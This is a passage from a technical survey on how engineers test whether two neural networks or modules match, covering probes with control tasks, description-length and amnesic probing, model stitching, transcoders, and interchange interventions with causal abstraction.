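To test for a match with probes, the engineer trains a probe on the same layer of each network and compares the scores. In networks A and D, the probed property could be relu(x − 1), which is how far x exceeds 1. A linear probe on D predicts this property perfectly because D's third neuron computes it. No linear probe on A can do so, for the same reason that no linear map turns A's representation into D's. If the probes are equally well trained, a large gap like this is good evidence that the layers differ, but equal scores are much harder to interpret.

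### How much of the score comes from the probe?

A powerful probe can learn a task that the network never learned. A language model's layers usually reveal which word the model is processing, so a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure this kind of memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

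These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the 1,000-neuron probe is so good at memorising that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

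*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels don't isolate the probe's contribution. A probe can learn the control task only if the representation identifies the word, so its accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognise individual words in the layer being tested.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead penalize the probe for its complexity. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small batch without any predictions. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, since a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything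 sent so far and continue. If the layer encodes the property plainly, the probe needs few examples and the total number of bits is small.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe's accuracies on real tags (97.5%) and random tags (91.9%) look similar, but encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits, compared with 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%, compared with 93.7% on the real ones), but the random tags still took more kilobits to encode (302, compared with 173).

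Researchers still use control tasks on models much newer than ELMo. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' ROC AUC was higher than the control probes' by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

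### Properties that the input gives away

Even a selective probe may find only what is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that any method could do with the full input:

normalised score = (probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the floor is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the floor is 0.5.

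Garg applied this to published probes that identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation's text reached 92% to 98%. Any network that preserves the wording could pass such a test, so equal scores from two networks would be almost no evidence of a match.

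Probes for truth did better. Garg trained a text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, where it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The published probes scored 97% on the same transfer, so the wording of the statements can't explain their accuracy.

### Does the probe work on new data?

A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property in its training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and those from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had a ROC AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

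One possible explanation is that the early layers record whether two things are associated. Paris and France are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Probes on an early and a middle layer can therefore score the same on ordinary statements while detecting different properties. The same could happen with probes on two networks, so an engineer should also test both probes on data where the property and its likely substitutes differ.

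How well probes transfer varies a lot between properties. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others, though less accurately. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language proficiency performed 37.9% worse on new collections of learners' writing, apparently because they had learned to detect language and topic.

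*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those types. Transfer between sycophancy and the five types was much better in base models than in chat models. Further training can therefore change how a model's encodings of two properties relate, and an engineer who checks each property with its own probe would miss that change.

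### Present but unused

A network can also encode a property without using it. For example, D computes relu(x − 1) in two neurons that cancel each other. Researchers test whether a network uses a property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the information a probe can find in it. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information from the last layer changed BERT's accuracy at predicting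 words from 94.0% to 94.2%, so word prediction didn't depend on it there. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, the same erasure lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

Researchers often delete only the direction that the probe found, which can wrongly suggest that a network needs the property. In D, if the probe uses the third neuron, deleting that neuron makes the output wrong for x above 1. But a new probe can read the same number from the fourth neuron, and deleting both neurons makes the output correct again.

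*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found the same problem in trained networks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction removed nearly a third of the task accuracy, although a refitted probe was as accurate as before. The opposite error occurred in a pretrained model fine-tuned to report whether a bit string contained an odd number of ones. Deleting one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but erasing every direction that a linear probe could use removed almost all of it.

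Thorough erasure can remove too much, however. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment and needed 765 projections to erase detailed parts of speech from a layer with 768 neurons. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it even further, to 4.9%, so the fall was not evidence that BERT used parts of speech. A newer method, LEACE, needed only 45 projections. Accuracy fell to 71.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%, which is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

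Even a precise erasure method removes whatever is correlated with the property. In D, relu(x − 1) tends to rise with x, so erasing every linear trace of relu(x − 1) would also remove part of x and damage the output. Erasure also doesn't show how a network uses a property, which interchange interventions can test.

### One network's probe on another

Two networks can both represent a property, and even use it, but encode it in unrelated ways, as the modular-addition networks with different frequencies do. From either network's circles, a linear probe can perfectly identify which of the 59 numbers a is by giving each number c the score cos w(a − c), which is highest when c = a. But a probe fitted to one network would do no better than guessing on the other, because no linear map relates the two sets of circles.

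Carrying a probe across therefore tests for a shared encoding, which is a stronger kind of match than equal accuracy. Suppose M is a linear map, fitted on ordinary text, that predicts network A's activations from network B's. To apply A's probe to B's activations, translate them first:

w·(M·h_B) = (Mᵀw)·h_B

The right-hand side is a probe on B with weights Mᵀw. Nobody has trained this probe on labeled activations from B, so it can succeed only if M aligns the two encodings.

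In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this with probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In all 12 combinations of model pair and property, the carried probe's ROC AUC exceeded 0.5 by 81% to 91% as much as that of the receiving model's own probe. For example, 0.90 compared with 0.97 would count as 85%. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transferred, because ROC AUC can't exceed 1. On a scale without that limit, they were 65% to 79%. A probe that relies on a cue in the wording could also transfer, so a carried probe needs the same checks on new data as any other.

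Sadeghi and Becker also compared reading a property with steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the output. The usual steering direction runs from the average activations for one label to the average for the other. Within each model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the answers as steering with that direction. Between models, the carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, less than the carried probe kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. The models seem to be more alike in where a property can be read than in how it can be changed, although errors in the linear map may explain part of the gap. By the criteria they had set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

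A probe can fail when moved to another model even if that model represents the property. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not for identifying code or languages. Retraining them on the same features restored their performance, so the larger model had the information but needed different probe weights.

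### What many probes add up to

An engineer could test hundreds of properties and hope that together they establish a match. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, provide a way to work out what such a set can prove. They define the usable information that a layer Z holds about a property Y, for a chosen family of probes, as

usable information = (lowest loss without Z) − (lowest loss with Z)

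Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer beyond what the other supplies. Representational similarity is the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input.

Agreement on a detailed task implies agreement on any coarser task derived from it. If two layers hold the same information about which of 100 classes a photograph belongs to, they also hold the same information about which of 20 broader groups it belongs to, because the class determines the group. The reverse is false because a layer can distinguish flowers from fish without distinguishing roses from tulips. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so agreement on it covers every property that the input determines. Almudévar and Ortega, who did not test transformers, found the expected relationship between classes and groups in vision models, with rare exceptions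 that they attribute to noise in training.

Probes are coarse tasks, so a set of them can miss any difference finer than their labels. They can also miss differences in how two layers combine the information they store. Suppose one layer stores a number from 0 to 3 as two bits, and another stores the same two bits plus a third neuron that is active only when the bits differ. Linear probes for "at least 2" and "odd" are perfect on both layers, and the two answers together identify the number. But a linear probe for "1 or 2" works only on the layer with the third neuron. Layers that agree on the number are guaranteed to agree on everything derived from it only if the family of probes includes ones that can combine the answers.

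Choosing the properties at random doesn't solve the problem. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that if training penalises large probe weights, the normalised average agreement between two layers' best linear readouts, over random uncorrelated targets, equals linear CKA. If training penalises large readouts instead, it equals the average squared correlation from CCA. Averaging over enough random probes therefore gives the same similarity scores, with the same weaknesses. Bertram and colleagues cite simulations by Avitan and Golan in which the model with the best linear readout was often not the one that generated the data. A well-chosen probe can show a difference that the average misses. In the earlier pair of networks with a CKA of 0.9999, a probe for one network's low-variance coordinate would succeed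 on that network and fail on the other.

More powerful probes make layers look more alike. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem after extended reasoning. A linear probe reached a ROC AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a property is absent. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that every layer of a fully invertible network contains all the information in the input, so unrestricted probes would find every property in every layer. Such probes also couldn't distinguish A from D, because x can be recovered from both hidden layers and relu(x − 1) can then be computed from x.

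## Does a component match if it can be swapped into the other network?

An engineer can test a retrained module by putting it in the original's place and checking whether the network still works. The reference can be written as late(m(early(x))), where m is the original module, "early" is everything before it and "late" is everything after it. The engineer replaces m with the retrained module m′ and compares late(m′(early(x))) with the reference's output. This is still an output test, although the swap happens inside the network. The early layers determine which inputs m′ receives, and the late layers determine which differences between its outputs and m's affect the final output.

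The limits of output-only tests therefore also apply to the module. Two modules can give the same output for every input and still differ inside, as networks A and D do. A swap can also fail for a trivial reason, such as C's activations being twice as large as A's. Stitching handles such mismatches by training a small layer to convert one network's activations into a form the other can use.

### How stitching works

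Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Take the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), and freeze the weights of both.
2. Put a connecting layer between them, usually a linear map plus a constant. Image networks apply the same map at every position in the image, and transformers apply it to every token.
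3. Train only the connecting layer, using the task's inputs and correct answers.
4. Subtract the receiver's original error from the joined network's error. The result is the stitching penalty.

With C as the sender and A as the receiver, training would find the factor of ½ and the penalty would be zero. The penalty is also zero for stitching A and D in either direction, although their hidden layers are not linearly equivalent. The connecting layer from D to A drops D's two extra activations. The connecting layer from A to D sets them to zero, which leaves D's output unchanged.

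Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, count this tolerance as an advantage over similarity scores. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a connecting layer can discard them. They also argue that the connecting layer has to be simple, because when they retrained all of the receiver's late layers instead, the result could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

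Bansal and colleagues took early results as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. When they joined image classifiers that had started from different random weights, the error rose by at most 3%. When one network had learned from labels and the other mostly without them, the error rose by at most 5%, even though the CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Untrained senders did much worse, especially at later layers. Early layers from a network trained on more data could improve the receiver.

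### Stitches that work too well

In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues joined layers that should not match. They trained 16 small ResNets (image networks built as a chain of blocks) on CIFAR-10 and joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. They expected each of the sender's layers to fit only one or two of the receiver's, at a similar depth. But a late layer of the sender worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver, however far apart the two were.

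One possible explanation is that the connecting layer needs to pass on little more than the class, such as "truck", and can do so in any form the receiver can use. That form might be nothing like the receiver's normal activations. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the two, but the results were inconclusive.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) found much stronger evidence. For each layer, they trained a detector to recognise activations unlike those that ordinary images produce there. The detector could often separate the connecting layer's output from the receiver's normal activations almost perfectly, even though the joined network was very accurate. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself and started with a connecting layer that changed nothing. Training had moved the activations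 away from a perfect match because this helped with the task.

They also checked whether stitching identifies the right layer. Each layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method identified the right layer for ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs).

| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Same depth, ResNet | Same depth, ViT |
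|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

All the methods had trouble matching layers at the same depth in transformers, perhaps because neighbouring layers really are alike. That similarity doesn't explain failing to match a layer with itself.

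### Joining networks that rely on different cues

A low stitching penalty doesn't even show that two networks use the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to rely on shape, by giving it digits on random backgrounds, and another to rely on colour. They then stitched the colour network's early layers into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour, so a network could classify them by shape or by colour. The joined network was more accurate than the original shape network at every layer they tried.

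The colour network might have passed on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained only on grey digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer on colour patches, so no image given to the joined network contained a digit. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer where they stitched it, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

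They then replaced the sender with random vectors. They generated ten, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these copies to the connecting layer as if they were activations. This worked just as well. They also tried larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on recordings of birdsong. The table gives the accuracy of the joined network.

| Sender | Receiver | Joined before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final layer | Receiver on its own task |
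|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of photograph | Birdsong | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |
| Clusters of random noise | Photographs | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |

Linear algebra explains much of this. If a layer's activations form ten tight clusters, each cluster is almost a single vector. If those ten vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors in a wide layer almost always are, then for any ten targets, some linear map sends the vectors to them. The connecting layer can therefore send the cluster for "red" to the receiver's usual activations for "0". When Smith and colleagues added noise to the clusters so that they overlapped, accuracy fell.

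When the networks are joined just before the final layer, the receiver contributes almost nothing. Suppose the final layer computes Wz + b from its input z, and the connecting layer supplies z = Sh, where h is the sender's activation vector. The logits are then (WS)h + b. If W's rows are linearly independent, training can make WS any matrix of the right size, so the joined network is a linear probe on the sender. A low penalty here shows that the sender's layer separates the classes, which any good classifier's last hidden layer does.

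*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves that stitching adds little error when the two layers have a high kernel alignment (a relative of CKA), provided that the receiver's late layers cannot greatly magnify small changes. The converse doesn't hold, since layers that can be stitched with little added error aren't necessarily similar.

The most striking of these experiments trained the connecting layer on a task the receiver had never learned. A defender of stitching could object that an engineer comparing two networks would not do this. The experiment with matching colours and digits followed the normal procedure, but it left open whether information about shape had leaked through. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) provide better evidence in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained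 a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added coloured pixel that gave away the class. The sender did barely better than chance on photographs without the pixel, so it had learned little usable information about the objects. But when the test images contained the pixel, its late layers could still be stitched into an ordinary classifier with little loss.

### Matching the activations directly

One repair is to stop training the connecting layer on the task. In direct matching, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares with task training, the researcher chooses the linear map T that minimises the average of

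‖T(sender's activations for x) − (receiver's activations for x)‖

Direct matching needs no labels, and Balogh and Jelasity calculated T from only 100 images. They then ran the joined network and measured its accuracy as before. Direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself. When it gave a high score, the detectors classified the activations it produced as normal.

The method measures the remaining distance between the activations and the accuracy of the joined network, and the accuracy can be perfect even when the activations don't match. With A as the sender and D as the receiver, no linear map can reproduce D's two copies of relu(x − 1), so the distance is above zero if the test includes numbers above 1. But direct matching gives both copies the same approximation, and D's output weights cancel the two out. The joined network therefore still returns exactly x, and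 only the distance reveals the extra neurons.

Direct matching can also be too strict, because it counts differences that don't affect the late layers. It also doesn't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching, too, gave high similarity between the late layers of the pixel network and those of the ordinary classifier. If the pixel and the object always appear together, matching activations on those images can't show which one each network responds to.

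### Using inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to train the connecting layer. For each training image, they started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the sender's activations at the join were nearly the same as for the original. The new image keeps what the sender responds to but can otherwise look completely different. They trained the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's behaviour on these synthetic images, then tested the joined network on normal ones. They call the method invariance-aware stitching because a network is "invariant" to changes it doesn't respond to.

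For example, suppose the sender passes on only x₁, the receiver returns x₂, and the two are always equal in the ordinary data. A connecting layer that multiplies by 1 then works perfectly. The synthetic inputs keep x₁ but can have any x₂. If x₂ is random with an average of 0, the receiver's output has no relation to x₁, so the best multiplier is 0. The joined network then returns 0 instead of x₂ on ordinary inputs, which reveals the mismatch.

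In the experiments, agreement between the joined network and the pixel network's receiver quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. The method also ranked the other senders in a sensible order: the receiver itself fitted best, followed by a copy trained from another random start, then a network trained mostly without labels. The method largely stopped the connecting layer from using cues that were new to both networks.

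The training target has to be the receiver's own outputs. When the researchers used the original images' labels instead, the method no longer detected the difference, because a label stays the same however strange the synthetic image is for the receiver. Ordinary networks trained from different random starts also differ somewhat in what they ignore, so an engineer needs the score between such networks as a baseline, as with similarity scores. The method has so far been limited to image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for deciding which stitching score is correct.

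### Replacement parts trained to copy a module

To make language models easier to understand, researchers can train a new component to imitate a module instead of taking one from another network. A transcoder, for example, replaces a transformer's MLP, the block that processes each token's activations separately. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with only a few of its features active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the activations they receive.

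A transcoder that reproduces an MLP's outputs may still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, built a small example in which this happens. The original module takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = relu(xᵢ) + relu(−xᵢ)

Most of the inputs are random, with many zeros. On this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the same two neurons for each number. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognises p and produces its answer in a single step:

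p·relu(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With λ = 10 and b = 29, for instance, this feature has an activation of 1 when the input is p and correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. The original module needs three active neurons for the same input, so the shortcut has a lower activity penalty. Olah found that the transcoder's ordinary features for these three numbers had changed to stay off for p.

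Changing one input slightly shows the difference. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.99, the original's first three outputs are (0.99, 1, 1). The shortcut's activation falls to 10 × 2.99 − 29 = 0.9, so if the other features stay off, the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The change in x₁ affects all three outputs in the transcoder, but only y₁ in the original. Someone using the transcoder to explain the module would wrongly conclude that the module had memorised p.

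Olah's proposed repair is to match the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Near p, the first three rows and columns are

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, each output | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For a ReLU layer, each active neuron adds the products of its incoming and outgoing weights to this table, so reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the table. Comparing entire tables would take a lot of computation in a large model, but training can instead compare the tables' effects on random vectors. In the toy model, training this way removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

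Olah stresses that the results are preliminary. He also expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out. Networks with different mechanisms can also have the same Jacobian. Networks A and D do, wherever it is defined, because they compute the same function and D's extra neurons contribute 1 − 1 = 0. Jacobian matching still improves on an ordinary comparison because it tests the function around each training input as well as at the input itself.

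How much of the computation a replacement covers also matters. Transcoders that each replace a single MLP have to produce the right activations after every layer, which leaves them little room to depart from the original's steps. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a feature can contribute directly to several later layers. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, they can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations with the same behaviour.

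Suppose a model determines whether an odd number of three bits a, b and c are 1, by first checking whether a and b differ and then comparing the result with c. The following sum gives the same answer for all eight possible inputs:

relu(a − b − c) + relu(b − a − c) + relu(c − a − b) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

No part of the replacement checks whether a and b differ, so it has no counterpart to the model's intermediate result. Running it on every input would not reveal this.

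### When a successful swap is enough

A successful swap shows that two parts are interchangeable on the inputs and in the surrounding network used in the test. That may be enough for a team that has retrained one module and will run it between the same unchanged parts on the same kind of data, even if the new module works differently from the old one. If the swap needed a trained connecting layer, the team has to keep that layer as part of the module. Balogh and Jelasity cite several projects that join pieces of different-sized networks to save computation, without depending on similar representations.

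The swap test is not enough if somebody will later use the module differently. Suppose a team replaces D's hidden layer with one that computes (relu(x), relu(−x), 0, 0). D still returns x for every input, so the replacement passes. But the team could no longer get relu(x − 1) by retraining only the output weights, as it could with the original hidden layer. A monitoring probe that reads the third neuron would also stop working, because that neuron is now always zero.

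Replacement modules can each pass when tested alone and still fail when combined. Suppose one module passes (x, 0) to a second, which returns the first number. Replacing the first module with one that passes (x, 5) doesn't change the output, because the second module ignores the 5. Replacing only the second module with one that adds the two numbers doesn't change the output either, because the original first module always supplies a zero. With both replacements in place, the network returns x + 5 instead of x.

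## Can interventions show that two networks run the same algorithm?

Swapping a module tests whether its outputs suit the rest of the network, but not how it produces them. To test the steps of a computation, researchers can use an interchange intervention. Without changing any weights, they copy some activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

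### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and researchers believe that it adds a and b first. Every order of addition gives the same total, so an output-only test can't confirm this. An interchange intervention can test it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (5, 2, 4), and record the activations that supposedly hold a + b. The output is 11.
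3. Run the base input again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. The source's partial sum is 7 and the base's third number is 3, so the output should be 10.

Other outputs would suggest other explanations:

| What the swapped activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| b + c | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| a + b + c | 11 |
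| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

A single swap can also give the predicted output by chance. For example, the first two rows of the table would both give 12 if the source were (4, 5, 6). Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's prediction.

If the predictions hold for every permitted swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this with a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. The map must produce every combination of values the variables can take, and changing the activations must have the same effect as changing the matching variables. The strictest version allows any change to any variable. Researchers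 normally use a weaker version, inserting only values that actual inputs can produce, like the 7 above.

### Finding a value that is spread over several neurons

The partial sum may not have a neuron of its own. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons,

h₁ = 2(a + b) + c and h₂ = (a + b) − 2c

and the output is (3h₁ − h₂)/5, which equals a + b + c. The base input gives activations of (9, −3) and the source input gives (18, −1). Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 11.4, swapping only the second gives 5.6, and swapping both gives 11. None of these is the predicted 10.

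However, the partial sum does have a direction, since each increase of 1 in a + b adds 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂. Changing the partial sum from 3 to 7 along this direction, with c fixed, gives activations (17, 1) and an output of (51 − 1)/5 = 10.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced, looks for such directions automatically. It uses a matrix Q that rotates or reflects the layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers decide beforehand how many of the new coordinates to assign to each variable, and then swap only those:

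new h = Q⁻¹(selected coordinates of Qh_source + remaining coordinates of Qh_base)

Researchers freeze the network's weights and train Q to make the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Then they measure the IIA on new swaps. A high IIA therefore shows that training found a map under which the algorithm fits the network. This is weaker evidence that the network runs the algorithm if training could easily have found such a map for a wrong algorithm.

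### Any algorithm fits if the map is complex enough

The definition of causal abstraction does not require Q to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction, in the weaker sense, of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. Finite texts and digital images meet this condition.
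2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but in practice these models seem able to produce every token.

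A network that contains no partial sum illustrates why the second and third assumptions matter so much. Suppose one of its layers stores the input (1, 2, 3) as the code 123, and later layers look up the total in a table. A sufficiently complex map can read the three digits from the code, add the first two, and output the sum as the variable a + b. When researchers change this variable from 3 to 7, the map can compute the new total, 10, and return a code whose table entry is 10, such as 523. Every swap succeeds because the map does the addition. A different map could make the network appear to add b and c first.

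The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore also ran experiments using reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. One task was indirect-object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses B for ABAB or A for ABBA.

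The researchers tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size, even when the models had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover the models with random weights, because it assumes that the network solves the task and they can't. But their perfect scores show the practical problem more clearly than the theorem does, because these models haven't learned anything that the scores could reflect.

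Restricting the map to rotations and reflections prevents much of this. A rotation can't look up an answer or compare two names, so any variable it isolates must already lie along some direction in the layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own accuracy. The IIA of an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start.

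Restricting the map to be linear can miss variables that a network may encode nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also tested a small network that received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With a linear map, the IIA for the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, fell substantially in the third layer. With a nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. Perhaps the third layer encodes the two comparisons nonlinearly, or perhaps the map computed them itself. The same kind of map also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, so its high score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

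Powerful probes cause the same difficulty, and some of the same remedies apply. Researchers can measure how complex a map must be to succeed. In the 410-million-parameter model, one-layer and two-layer nonlinear maps reached a perfect IIA only as training advanced, so a simpler map was enough for the trained model than for the random one. Researchers can also test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. Neither remedy provides a principled limit on how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear explanation of their language-model results but acknowledge that they can't justify this formally.

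### Many explanations of one small network

Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose a network's hidden layer holds a, b and c in three neurons, and the output adds all three at once. In a base run with activations (1, 2, 3), researchers can change a + b from 3 to 7 while leaving a − b at −1. The activations become (3, 4, 3) and the output is 10, which matches the algorithm that adds a and b first. From the same base run, they can instead change b + c from 5 to 6 while leaving b − c at −1. The activations become (1, 2.5, 3.5) and the output is 7, which matches the algorithm that adds b and c first. Both algorithms would have an IIA of 100%, although the network never computes either partial sum as a separate step.

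Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every circuit. They did this in two ways, corresponding to the field's two main strategies.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed all the neurons and connections outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, then tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If "on" means above 0.5, the neuron computes OR, but if it means above 1.5, it computes AND. Either description can be acceptable if the later neurons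 also have gates that fit it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

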